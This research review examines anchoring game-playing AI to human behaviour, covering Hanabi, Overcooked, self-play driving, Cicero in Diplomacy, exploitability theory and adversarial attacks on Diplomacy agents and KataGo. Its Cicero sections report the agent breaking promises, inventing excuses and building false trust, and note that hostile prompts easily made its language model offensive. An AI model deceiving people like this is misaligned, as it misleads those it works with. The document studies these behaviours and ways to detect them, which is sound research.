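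Hu and colleagues suspected that piKL3's advantage would show mainly with strong players, so they invited experts to alternate between the two agents for up to 20 games. The experts averaged 22.23 with piKL3 and 21.21 with the plain best response, and reached a perfect score in 31.9% and 22.5% of games, respectively. Both differences favor piKL3, but neither is significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.097 and 0.058). The experts also knew which agent they were playing with. Even a clear win would not have isolated the effect of the anchor, because piKL3 also had a better model of human players and searched before each move. The researchers could not run enough games to test these three components separately.

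### Stand-ins for people

Trials like these are expensive, so the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* uses anchored agents as stand-ins for people. The two-player stand-ins are built on imitation policies trained on 101,096 games from the website hanab.live. Entrants receive only 1,858 of these games and may test their agent in 1,000 games with the stand-ins, which stay on the organisers' server.

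The table gives average scores for the two-player game. The last row used the full collection of games, so it shows what is possible with abundant data.

| Agent | Human games | Score with the stand-ins |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | none | 21.04 |
| Best response to an imitation policy | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 |
| Self-play with an anchor | 1,858 | 12.76 |
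| Self-play | none | 10.16 |
| Imitation policy | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Best response to an imitation policy | full collection | 22.59 |

With so little data, anchored self-play did better than imitation and ordinary self-play but worse than three methods that used no human data. The anchor was very weak, since the imitation policy usually lost all its lives. Hanabi may also take more examples to learn than driving, because a driver who avoids collisions already does much of what other drivers want, while a Hanabi hint can mean almost anything until the partners share a convention.

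Anchored training produced the stand-ins, so a high score shows that an agent plays well with that training's approximation of a person. The stand-ins predicted 63% of human moves, three to eight percentage points below the imitation policies they started from. They gave hints about as often as people do, but the designers had not yet tested them in games with people. Any bias in the stand-ins should, if anything, have favoured the anchored entrant, which used the same kind of training, so it does not explain why Off-Belief Learning won.

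### Conventions without human data

Off-Belief Learning avoids private codes by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. At the first level, the agent assumes those moves were random, so it learns only the literal content of a hint about the cards. At the next level, it assumes its partner played like a first-level agent, and so on. Moves therefore get their meanings from the rules of the game rather than from accidents of one training run. Off-Belief Learning's score of 21.04 is the best evidence here that careful training can replace human data, although it comes from games with stand-ins for human players.

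Other-Play, which did better than ordinary self-play when paired with members of a board game club, removes a narrower class of conventions. Hanabi's colours are interchangeable, so the method randomly relabels them for each partner during training. A rule such as "a red hint means discard" then fails, because the partner may see red as blue. But its designers have to specify which parts of the game are interchangeable, and the method cannot choose between conventions that differ in other ways. With the stand-ins, its median score was 19 but its average was only 13.91, so some games must have gone very badly.

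A third approach trains the agent with many different partners. Researchers have tested it mainly in a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks prepare soup together. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) had found that agents trained without human data played this game very well with themselves but drastically worse with a model of a human player. In response, Strouse and colleagues introduced Fictitious Co-Play in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021). They trained many self-play agents separately and kept copies from early, middle and late training, so that some were clumsy and others skilled, then trained one new agent to work well with all of them.

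With human partners, this agent scored significantly higher than one trained with a model of human play, and people preferred it. The losing agent's training did use human data, but the human model was its partner, not its anchor. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* went further by training partners to differ in conventions as well as skill. In its Overcooked trial, people averaged 3.25 with an expert human partner, and only the agent trained this way scored significantly higher than that (p = 0.045).

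Such methods can prepare an agent only for the partners they generate. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example in which onion soup is the quickest way to score, so every self-play partner makes it. When a person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, the Fictitious Co-Play agent ruins it. Training more partners the same way would not help, because nothing in that training would lead them to prefer tomatoes.

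GIGAFLOW, a driving simulator from Apple, is an ambitious attempt to do without human data. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* reports that a policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving set records on three benchmarks, including one with recorded human traffic. In simulation, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. Training used no human driving data, but the designers supplied a good deal of human knowledge through nine separately tuned reward terms and a wide variety of simulated drivers.

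In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried a similar approach on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and they hope to use the result on real roads there. Their two models scored about 30 out of 100 on one standard benchmark, compared with 93 for GIGAFLOW. The models were about a tenth of the size and had trained on different maps, so their scores are weak evidence of what GIGAFLOW's method can achieve at full scale.

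One of their tests clearly shows a private driving convention. They set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road that had a give-way line. There were no collisions, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. When the researchers hid the lines from the agents, the outcome changed in only one encounter. Both cars used the same policy, so they agreed on who should go first without using the rule a human driver would rely on.

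The reward had no term for giving way, so the agents had no incentive to learn the rule. Sisask and colleagues suggest that new reward terms, such as a penalty for passing a pedestrian who is waiting to cross, could teach some of the missing behaviour. But they have not found a general way for a program to decide whether a car has properly given way, and for behaviour like this they suggest adding human data to self-play.

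## How did Cicero keep its negotiation human, and could it be manipulated?

Cicero plays the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in private before every turn. It sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, many of them about exact joint plans. If copies of Cicero had practised negotiating with each other for reward, their English could easily have drifted, as other agents' English did in 2017.

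Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, avoided language drift by keeping language out of self-play. Cicero's language model learned to write messages by imitating people and was never rewarded for winning, so no phrase could become more common because it had helped a copy of Cicero win. Self-play trained only the networks that propose moves and estimate the value of positions, and the copies exchanged no messages during it. During a game, a planner picks the moves and the language model writes messages to fit them.

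### One turn, from conversation to orders

Take a turn in which Cicero plays Austria. It has asked Italy to support its army into Bohemia, and Italy has asked for support into Bulgaria in return. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022), in *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, give the details of what happens next:

1. A network trained on human games reads the board, the recent orders and Cicero's conversations, and predicts every player's orders. This is the anchor policy, and it changes with each new message.
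2. Cicero lists up to 35 possible sets of orders for each player. Some come from the anchor and others from the self-play policy, which may suggest strong moves that people overlook.
3. It runs DiL-piKL, the version of piKL with a mixture of anchor strengths, for itself and Italy alone. It then does the same for itself and each of the other five players.
4. It combines the six predictions, giving more weight to orders that tend to occur together.
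5. It chooses its own orders.
6. It forms an intent, which consists of its own orders and the orders it would like Italy to give.
7. The language model writes a message based on the conversation, the board and the intent. Cicero sends the message if it passes a set of filters.

Cicero repeats this process as messages come and go, and at the end of the turn it plays the orders it chose last.

Step 3 simulates players in pairs because their conversations are private. If all seven players took part in one simulation, France could prepare for an attack that Austria and Italy had agreed on in secret. But separate predictions miss agreements among the other players. Germany may have promised to support a French army into either Ruhr or Munich, and Cicero has no record of which. Step 4 makes it more likely that the two players' predicted orders match.

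In step 5, Cicero picks the orders $a_i$ that maximise

$$u_i(a_i,\pi_{-i})+\lambda\ln\tau_i(a_i),\qquad\lambda=0.003.$$

The first term is Cicero's expected score against the orders it predicts for the other players. The second favours orders that a person would probably give after the same conversation. As in the no-press agents, λ is smaller for Cicero's own choice than for most of the simulated players, whose values range from 0.001 to 0.3.

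For Italy's part of the intent, Cicero considers only orders that are fairly likely under both the planner's prediction and a model of what people would propose at that point. From these it picks the ones that would help Cicero most. Its requests therefore tend to be ones the other player might accept.

### Matching words to moves

The language model had to learn which messages go with which moves, but the 12.9 million human messages in its data were not labeled with intents. The researchers couldn't simply use the orders that players gave at the end of the turn as labels, because people lie and change their minds.

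They therefore trained another network to predict orders from conversations, leaving out the 5% of turns in which a player seemed most likely to have lied. To find those turns, they estimated how likely the other player was to complain afterward with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". To label a message, they cut the conversation off there, added invented replies in which both players confirmed their orders, and recorded what the network then predicted. In a test on 194 messages, the labels contained the orders discussed in the message in 97% of cases, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

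The intents made Cicero's messages more reliable. Two expert players, both co-authors of the paper, rated messages for 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. They judged 93% of Cicero's messages to be consistent with its plan, compared with 76% of those from a language model that saw only the conversation. The intents and the board also helped the model predict human messages, lowering perplexity from 8.02 to 7.70, whereas training for points had raised perplexity in 2017.

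A conversation can still deteriorate without any training, because a language model imitates its own earlier messages. One short, dull message makes another more likely. The researchers blocked exact repetitions and runs of very short messages to break this cycle.

### A joint anchor in place of simulated talk

The self-play networks were never given any messages, but they had to estimate what positions are worth to people who can talk. Simulating the conversations would have taken an enormous amount of compute, so Bakhtin and colleagues relied on human moves, which reflect the conversations that came before them.

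Suppose France moves to Ruhr or Munich equally often, and Germany supports each move equally often. Because they talk, their orders match 90% of the time. An anchor that treats each player separately includes only the even splits, so it predicts that their orders match half the time. A value network trained with that anchor would underrate positions where France needs German help.

The researchers' solution was CoShar piKL (short for correlated and shared piKL), which uses one anchor for the combined orders of all seven players. If $a$ is such a combination and $Q_i(a_i)$ is the average reward to player $i$ from its own part, the basic step is

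$$\pi(a)\propto\tau(a)\exp\left(\sum_i\frac{Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\right).$$

In the example, the joint anchor gives each matching pair of orders a probability of 45% and each mismatch 5%. Suppose Munich is worth 0.03 more to France, Germany has no preference, and λ is also 0.03. This multiplies the weight of both combinations in which France moves to Munich by $e$, so France goes there about 73% of the time instead of 50%. The orders still match 90% of the time, so reward changes the plan but preserves the coordination that people achieve by talking.

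With 35 options for each of seven players, there are about 64 billion combinations, too many to calculate. The researchers sampled combinations as if the players chose separately, reweighted them using the joint anchor, and moved the self-play policy slightly towards the result at each training step. The anchor stayed fixed.

They then tested the resulting value network in an agent that played against six imitation agents whose orders were coordinated. The agent scored 55%, compared with 47% when it used a network trained with separate anchors. Against agents that did not coordinate, it scored 22% with the joint anchor and 26% with separate anchors. The joint anchor therefore helps when the other players coordinate, but it can mislead an agent when they don't.

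### What the filters caught

The language model still made mistakes. In one test game, Cicero asked Italy to move to Venice and later said it was "not a fan" of that move. The researchers added several filters, and these were the main three.

| Filter | What it is meant to block | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | Factual errors, contradictions and replies that do not fit the conversation | Caught 83% of nonsense in a set of 362 messages |
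| Intent | Messages that contradict Cicero's planned orders | Caught 65% of contradictions and rejected 24% of other messages |
| Value | Messages that would hurt Cicero's plan, for instance by revealing an attack | Experts preferred an accepted message to a rejected one 62% of the time |

The nonsense filter consists of 16 networks trained to tell human messages from damaged copies, such as one with "Paris" changed to "Picardy". It rejected 53% of drafts in the league games.

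The intent filter's 65% figure means that it caught 13 of only 20 contradictions among 1,013 messages. At the same rates, it would also have rejected nearly 240 harmless messages, about 18 for every contradiction it caught. An expert who reviewed the filter's work in five other games found that most of the blocked messages were not clearly inconsistent, but thought the conversation was better without them.

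Cicero needs the value filter because it bases its messages on the orders it intends to give. This makes Cicero easier to coordinate with, but it might tell a player which of their territories it is about to attack. For each of eight drafts, the filter estimates how the recipient would respond and how well Cicero's planned orders would then do. If the drafts differ enough, the filter removes the worst three, and Cicero sends one of the rest at random.

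The prospect of winning affects Cicero's choice of words only through this filter, and the influence is small. Keeping five drafts out of eight shifts the distribution of messages by a KL divergence of about ln(8/5), or 0.47, per message. The language model does not learn from the filter's choices, so the effect can't build up as it would in training. The filter also estimates the recipient's response from human data rather than from a partner that has adapted to Cicero.

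### Could a false message mislead it?

A policy that only imitates people is easy to mislead. In an example from Brown and colleagues, the imitation network assigns a 94% probability to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia would much rather see that army in Belgium, and thanks England for agreeing to send it there. England has not agreed to this, but the network now assigns Belgium a probability of 85%.

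In human games, people usually send such thanks after a real agreement. The network has learned that the thanks and the move go together, but not that the agreement causes both. Anyone who notices this can fake an agreement with one message.

The researchers write that Cicero's planning removes this weakness. Suppose Russia's message cuts the anchor's probability for Norway to 1%, against 85% for Belgium. In the formula for choosing orders, the anchor then favours Belgium by 0.003 × ln(0.85/0.01), or about 0.013. Cicero still goes to Norway if it is worth over 1.3 percentage points more of the final score to England than Belgium is. A false claim about what Cicero has agreed to can therefore change its orders only when the alternatives are worth nearly the same.

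An agent can also exploit an imitation policy through friendly chatter. One experiment put a single agent among six copies of another and varied how much the single agent talked. The talkative versions sent about four times as many messages. With seven players, an equal share of the score would be 14.3%.

| Single agent | Among six imitation agents | Among six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
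| Talkative Cicero | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Cicero without messages | 13.7% | not tested |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |
| Talkative imitation agent | 23.6% | 4.8% |

The imitation agents had learned that people who exchange many friendly messages tend to help each other, so extra messages won their support. Removing Cicero's intents or its nonsense filter did not lower its score with them, because the content of its messages mattered much less than how often it sent them. Extra messages had little effect on copies of Cicero.

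A lie can also work by changing Cicero's prediction of what the speaker will do. Cicero has no separate lie detector, but piKL combines what people usually do after such a message with whether breaking the promise would benefit the speaker. Suppose that people keep a certain kind of promise 90% of the time. Cicero's mixture of anchor strengths puts the chance of betrayal at about 60% if breaking the promise would raise the speaker's score by 5 percentage points, and at about 3% if it would lower it by 5 points. These figures leave out the adjustments Cicero makes to λ in uncertain positions.

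Bakhtin and colleagues illustrate this with a position in which Cicero, as France, is fighting England and offers to end the war. They compare three replies:

- England agrees to leave the English Channel if Cicero's fleet returns to the North Atlantic. Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw. It moves its fleet back and starts to move its armies away from the coast.
- England says it cannot trust Cicero. Cicero predicts an attack with a probability of about 90%, so it keeps its armies on the coast and attacks Edinburgh with its fleet.
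- England agrees, but only if Cicero also moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland. Cicero withdraws its fleet but leaves the armies where they are, because moving them would make it too vulnerable.

In the last case, Cicero accepts the part of the deal that would not harm it too much and ignores the rest. But this protection depends on how accurately Cicero estimates what each position is worth. If a player found a position that Cicero overrated, both parts of the planner might rate a false promise that led there as safe.

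The language model was easier to manipulate than Cicero's choice of moves. It rarely wrote anything offensive in a normal conversation, but Brown and colleagues found that hostile prompts could easily make it do so. The researchers relied on lists of banned words and phrases to block such messages.

### Forty games in an online league

The researchers entered Cicero in 40 games of an online league between August and October 2022. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Cicero averaged 25.8% of the score, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game.

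The scores in each game add up to 100%, so the second figure follows from the first. Cicero also scored well above an equal share of 14.3%. Among the 19 participants who played at least five games, it came second to a person who averaged 35.1% over 11 games.

Talking helped Cicero coordinate. Per game, it took part in 2.6 moves that one player supported and another carried out. The orders it had planned before any discussion would have produced 2.1. Human players took part in 3.5, so Cicero was still behind them in the part of the game that depends most on negotiation.

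The league told users on its website that it took part in AI research, but the researchers did not tell opponents that their game included an AI. In earlier no-press experiments, some players had tried to identify the agent in order to attack it. No message during the league games suggested that anyone had recognised Cicero, although one player voiced a suspicion afterwards. The researchers told everyone after the experiment. They think the short turns helped hide Cicero's mistakes, because hurried people make similar ones.

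The results therefore show how well Cicero negotiated with people who thought it was human and so had little reason to look for weaknesses specific to a program.

### "Largely honest and helpful"?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero's dialogue "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) searched the transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar" in *AI Deception*.

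In their strongest example, Cicero played France. It first agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea against England, then promised to help England if anyone invaded there. Once England was reassured, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. In another exchange, it agreed to a demilitarised zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that they attack England instead.

Cicero also made up facts about itself. When its servers failed for ten minutes and a player asked where it had been, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. The language model had learned from people, for whom such a statement could be true. The researchers knew about this tendency and tried to reduce it by blocking roughly 100 words and phrases, such as "timezone" and "internet".

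Cicero could have made many of the promises it broke without planning to deceive. It recalculates its orders after each message, and a promise affects its choice only through the anchor. Suppose an agreement makes keeping a promise 95% likely under the anchor and breaking it 5% likely. Breaking it then lowers Cicero's score by only 0.003 × ln 19, or about 0.9 percentage points. If a better opportunity outweighs that penalty, Cicero will take it, even if the promise matched its orders at the time.

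Park and colleagues argue that the North Sea case is different, because Cicero reassured England after planning the attack. But the planner works out only the current turn, and a network that imitates people supplies the intents for later turns. People often reassure those they are about to attack, so Cicero could have made a false promise about a later turn without calculating that it would help. This explanation is plausible but untested, and England was misled either way. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically creating false beliefs in pursuit of some goal, with or without conscious intention. Their examples show that Cicero could mislead people in this way, but not how often it did.

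The Cicero team does not seem to have replied formally, but two of its members have discussed the subject. *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* (Screenshot Media) quotes Noam Brown as saying that the team was "filtering out the most extreme forms of deception" but that Cicero would sometimes strategically leave out information.

Markus Zijlstra, an expert player on the team, gave a fuller account in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). He says that Cicero generally did not lie about its plans, because other players would stop trusting it if it lied often. When it was about to betray someone, the filters would reject every honest message, so Cicero sent nothing. (The value filter removes only three drafts out of eight, so the other filters must have contributed, or this account simplifies the process.) On the next turn, it would often apologise, saying it had not seen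 the player's message in time. Zijlstra thinks it learned this excuse from people who reply after a long silence. Players often accepted the excuse, provided Cicero did not use it on them repeatedly.

That excuse was false, so Zijlstra's account supports both sides. Basing Cicero's messages on its real plans reduced lies about the current turn but did not prevent misleading silences, broken promises or invented excuses.

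This kind of deception doesn't require words. Zijlstra also describes a no-press game against Diplodocus, the anchored agent from the 2022 tournament. Diplodocus entered his territory, then signalled friendship by repeatedly supporting his units when they did not need it. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it immediately attacked. An agent that has learned human conventions can also use them to win misplaced trust.

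### Playing with people who knew

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) measured how well Cicero communicates. In each of 24 games, two to four people played and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. The researchers told the players that some opponents were programs, gave them ten minutes per turn, and asked them to mark every message they believed was a lie, including their own.

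Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if it had played only as well as the people. Its strategy was clearly strong, but its advantage was smaller than 20 wins suggests.

The researchers recorded what each player planned to do before the discussion. An attempt at persuasion counted as successful if the recipient then made a suggested move that had not been in their plan. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, but in only 8.6% of their attempts to persuade Cicero. Cicero succeeded in 10.9% of its attempts to persuade people. It was harder to persuade than a person, but also much less persuasive.

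Cicero's design helps explain its weak persuasion. Its intents contain only moves, so Cicero cannot plan to ask a question, explain a proposal or build a friendship. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, found that people who used such tactics tended to gain more territory. The correlations were weak, between 0.13 for sharing personal thoughts and 0.24 for discussing specific moves, and players who are already doing well may have more allies to talk to. The same researchers found that training a language model on human messages made its tactics more like people's.

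People who played with Cicero marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. But a program that compared promises with final orders found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. About half of the program's detections were false alarms, and it could detect a broken alliance only if someone had promised a particular move. These figures suggest that Cicero broke specific promises less often than people did, but they do not show whether it was more honest overall.

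People also lied to Cicero more than to each other. They marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies, and 45 of their messages to other people. The paper reports these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all the messages people sent. Since people sent Cicero more than twice as many messages as they sent each other, a fairer comparison is 5.3% of messages to Cicero and 2.0% of messages to people. The researchers suggest that players thought Cicero would not hold a grudge.

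The lies did not prevent Cicero from winning, and its resistance to persuasion is some evidence that its planner protected it. But it may also have been resistant because conversation in general had little effect on it. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, says in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero "doesn't significantly react to what other players are saying". In 180 games among copies of Cicero, the most useful form of communication added 0.2 supply centres to a player's result, which could be due to chance, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

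### Using Cicero to detect deceptive offers

Cicero's estimates can also help people judge whether an offer is too good to be true. In one game, Italy promised France it would move an army to Munich. France believed the promise and left Burgundy exposed, and Germany took it.

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used Cicero's value network to look for such offers. Suppose player $j$ asks player $i$ to play $\hat a_i$ and promises $\hat a_j$ in return. Without the deal, $i$ would have played $a_i$, and $j$ may secretly intend to play $a_j$. The researchers calculate three quantities:

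$$\begin{aligned}\text{bait}&=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(a_i,\hat a_j),\\ \text{switch}&=u_i(\hat a_i,\hat a_j)-u_i(\hat a_i,a_j),\\ \text{edge}&=u_j(\hat a_i,a_j)-u_j(a_i,a_j).\end{aligned}$$

The bait is what the recipient would gain by accepting a sincere offer, the switch is what they would lose if the other player broke the promise, and the edge is what the deceiver would gain from being believed. A small network uses these numbers and the message's text to classify the message as deceptive or not.

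The researchers tested the detector on 1,000 messages between people, 80 of which the senders had marked as lies. It flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. It missed the other 61 lies, mostly because they did not propose a specific move. A Llama model with eight billion parameters caught more than half of the lies but flagged 45.5% of all messages, so fewer than one in ten of the messages it flagged were lies.

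Reviewers compared the flagged promises with the final orders in a larger collection that included Cicero's own games, and confirmed 72.7% of the detector's warnings. Some of the confirmed cases may have been changes of plan rather than lies, since the reviewers could see players' actions but not their intentions.

Experiments with newer language models could record intentions more directly. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) provides software that lets any language model play the full game. After each round of negotiation, the software prompts the model to note privately which moves it has agreed to and whether it means to carry them out. If these notes match the model's later moves, they could help researchers tell a planned betrayal from a change of mind.

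## Does staying close to human play protect against an adversary?

An anchor to human play gives no general protection against an opponent who searches for weaknesses, and a strong anchor can make an agent easier to exploit. The theory of two-player zero-sum games explains why. Trained adversaries have beaten both agents that imitate people and agents that learned by self-play alone. Nobody seems to have published the most direct test, attacking two agents that differ only in whether they have a human anchor.

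### How far piKL ends up from equilibrium

Jacob and colleagues prove that when both players in a two-player zero-sum game use piKL, their average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium. There, player $i$ may still be able to gain by switching policies, but by no more than

$$\lambda_i\beta_i,\qquad\beta_i=\max_a\ln\frac{1}{\tau_i(a)}.$$

The size of $\beta_i$ depends on the lowest probability that the anchor $\tau_i$ assigns to any action. If people choose every action at least 1% of the time, $\beta_i$ is at most 4.6, and with λ = 0.1 the possible gain is at most 0.46. If the anchor assigns zero probability to some action, $\beta_i$ is infinite and there is no guarantee.

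The proof uses the fact that piKL settles where neither player can improve their reward minus their penalty. A player who switched to always choosing action $a$ would incur a penalty of λ ln(1/τ(a)). If the switch raised the reward by more than that, it would improve the player's reward minus penalty, and the players would not have settled. The gain from switching is therefore at most λ ln(1/τ(a)).

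An outside adversary may win more than either player's limit, but no more than the sum of the two limits. Against its training partner, the first player falls short of the value of the game by at most $\lambda_1\beta_1$. Replacing that partner with a perfect adversary lowers the first player's payoff by at most another $\lambda_2\beta_2$.

These are upper limits, and the true figures can be much lower. But exploitability rose with λ when Jacob and colleagues ran piKL on Colonel Blotto, a game in which two players each divide ten coins among three fields and try to win the most fields. The theorem also covers only the single round that piKL plans. In a longer game, a value network estimates the payoffs in that round, and an adversary can also exploit errors in those estimates.

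*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) contains a second limit, which depends on how good the anchor is. Let $\epsilon$ be the exploitability of the two anchors, counting both players' possible gains together, and let $R$ be the largest payoff in the game. With the same λ for both players, the exploitability of the resulting policies is at most

$$\epsilon+R\sqrt{\frac{4\epsilon}{\lambda}}.$$

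If the anchors are hard to exploit, the players gain little by leaving them, so they stay close. As λ grows, the second term goes to zero and only the anchors' exploitability remains. If the anchors are an equilibrium, $\epsilon$ is zero and every λ is safe. The danger therefore comes from mistakes in the anchors, which a large λ preserves.

### A coin game and a road

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Suppose the agent wins a point if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. Showing heads half the time is safe, but the agent's anchor copies people, who in this example show heads 70% of the time. An adversary who always shows tails wins an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40 points per round against this anchor.

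Now let the agent train with piKL against an opponent whose anchor shows heads half the time. Write $p$ and $q$ for the agent's and the opponent's probabilities of showing heads. With the same λ for both, they settle where

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}+\frac{2(2q-1)}{\lambda},\qquad\ln\frac{q}{1-q}=-\frac{2(2p-1)}{\lambda}.$$

With λ = 1, the opponent learns to show tails about 60% of the time, which pushes the agent's rate of heads down to 60.6%. An adversary who then attacks the finished agent wins about 0.21 points per round. With λ = 0.1, the agent shows heads 50.2% of the time and the adversary wins only about 0.004 points per round, below the theorem's limit of 0.19.

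A strong anchor has the opposite effect in the earlier driving game, where two drivers whose anchors keep right 90% of the time each score 1 for choosing the same side. They settle where

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1}+\frac{2p-1}{\lambda},$$

with $p$ now the probability of keeping right. When λ is above about 0.18, this equation has only one solution, in which both drivers nearly always keep right. Below that value, a second stable solution appears, in which they nearly always keep left.

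| Anchor strength λ | Adversary's winnings per round of matching pennies | Could the two drivers settle on the left? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor alone | 0.40 | No |
| 1 | 0.21 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.016 | No |
| 0.1 | 0.004 | Yes |

Following the human habit helps on the road, where keeping right works as long as others do it too, but it is a mistake in matching pennies. A value of 0.2 happens to work fairly well for both games, but nobody can calculate such a value for a game as large as Diplomacy, which contains both kinds of situation. A player who supports an ally's attack needs to do what the ally expects, while a player choosing which of two cities to attack needs to be unpredictable.

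The agents that Bakhtin and colleagues built for Diplomacy use a smaller λ for their own moves than for most of the players they simulate. In matching pennies, this would make an agent easy to exploit. Suppose the agent simulates the game with λ = 1 and predicts that its opponent will show heads 40% of the time. If it chooses its own move with λ = 0.1, it shows tails about 97% of the time. An adversary who always shows heads would win 0.93 points per round, more than twice what the anchor alone would lose.

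Bakhtin and colleagues describe their method as a compromise between an equilibrium, imitation, and a best response to imitation. A best response to imitation does well against the predicted opponent but may do badly against anyone else. Their agents play a seven-player game and simulate a mixture of player types, so we can't infer from the coin game how exploitable they are. But the coin game shows that a low λ for an agent's own moves isn't evidence of safety if the agent expects its opponents to play like people.

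### When the anchor contains no mistakes

Some zero-sum games have many equilibria that are all equally safe. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the first player can bluff with the lowest card at any rate from zero to one third, provided the rest of their play matches that rate. *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy* (Leal, 2026) used this game and several small matrix games to test how an anchor affects exploitability. The games are small enough for a program to compute exact best responses, so the measurements are exact exploitabilities rather than lower bounds.

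When Leal anchored self-play to one of the equilibria, training usually ended at or very near that equilibrium, with a median exploitability of about 0.00000001. In one game, the policies sometimes settled on a different equilibrium that was just as hard to exploit. So training could preserve a person's preference for bluffing often or rarely with almost no increase in exploitability, as long as that preference was part of sound play.

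Leal then mixed random play into the anchors, so they were no longer equilibria. With the anchor held fixed at a strength of 0.5, exploitability rose to between 0.08 and 0.25. Human play in a complicated game is more like these flawed anchors than like an equilibrium, since people make mistakes.

A moving anchor can avoid this drawback. DeepNash, a program that plays the board game Stratego at master level, trains against a reference policy that it periodically moves towards its current policy. Leal found that this kind of training reached low exploitability, between 0.00001 and 0.001, even when the reference began as uniformly random play. But a moving reference, like the one in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, does not keep an agent close to its starting point, so the agent may lose the human conventions it needs to work with partners.

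Low exploitability also depends on how well training converges. With the solver's default settings, two of the games ended with exploitability between 0.18 and 0.33, which is about as high as with a flawed anchor, or higher. Smaller learning steps fixed this. Such a failure would be much harder to notice in a large game, where nobody can compute a best response.

### Attacks on Diplomacy agents

Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, measured how well an adversary could do against six copies of a fixed agent. They tested an imitation policy, which they call the blueprint, and SearchBot, which plans one turn ahead with networks trained on human games. SearchBot takes its candidate moves from the blueprint but is not penalized for departing from it.

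The researchers used three kinds of attacker. The first was a planner that looked one turn ahead for the best reply to the blueprint. The second was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to beat one specific agent. The third was a pair of human experts, Doug Moore and Marvin Fried, who finished first and second at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention. They took turns playing 35 games against each agent. An equal share of the score is 14.3%.

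| Attacker | Score against six blueprints | Score against six SearchBots |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the blueprint, one turn ahead | 69.3% | 11.1% |
| Trained adversary | at least 54% | at least 42%, against a simplified copy |
| Human experts | 22.5% | 5.7% |

The imitation policy was easy to exploit. The trained adversary took more than half of the total score, leaving under 8% for each of the six copies of the policy. The planner did even better, but it faced a version of the policy that chose its likeliest moves more often. The trained adversary faced a version with the amount of randomness that the researchers had found hardest to exploit.

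The human experts scored 22.5% against the blueprint, less than half the trained adversary's score. They scored 5.7% against SearchBot, which fits Gray and colleagues' description of it as unexploitable by expert humans, but the blueprint result shows that experts can miss much of the weakness a trained adversary finds. The low score against SearchBot may also partly reflect how well its six copies coordinated, since a lone outsider among copies of one agent often does badly.

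The 42% is harder to interpret because it comes from attacking an imitation of SearchBot. SearchBot itself took at least a minute per turn, too slow for the many games needed to train an adversary, so the researchers trained a network to imitate it. That network doesn't plan and plays worse than SearchBot, so they expect the real SearchBot to be much less exploitable.

Gray and colleagues also measured exploitability within single turns, where a program could compute best replies among 50 candidate moves. The blueprint was only slightly less exploitable than a policy that picked one of the 50 at random. Exploitability fell steadily as planning ran for longer. These figures were calculated as if everyone followed the blueprint for the rest of the game, but they are consistent with the theory that reward-seeking removes some of the weaknesses an agent copies from people.

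piKL lies between these two agents, since lowering λ moves it from imitation towards a planner much like SearchBot. No one appears to have trained adversaries against the versions in between. The tournament results of Diplodocus, Bakhtin and colleagues' anchored agent, do not tell us how it would fare against an adversary with thousands of practice games.

### Attacks on Go programs

Removing human data does not prevent exploitation either. Wang and colleagues trained adversaries that exploited KataGo, a program that learned through self-play. The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position but could not inspect its internals.

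When KataGo played without looking ahead, the researchers' first adversary tricked it into ending the game too early. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule to KataGo that stopped the trick, and they trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones.

This second adversary won 95.7% of its games against the patched KataGo, even when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of its games against the unpatched version searching ten million positions per move. The attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer's help.

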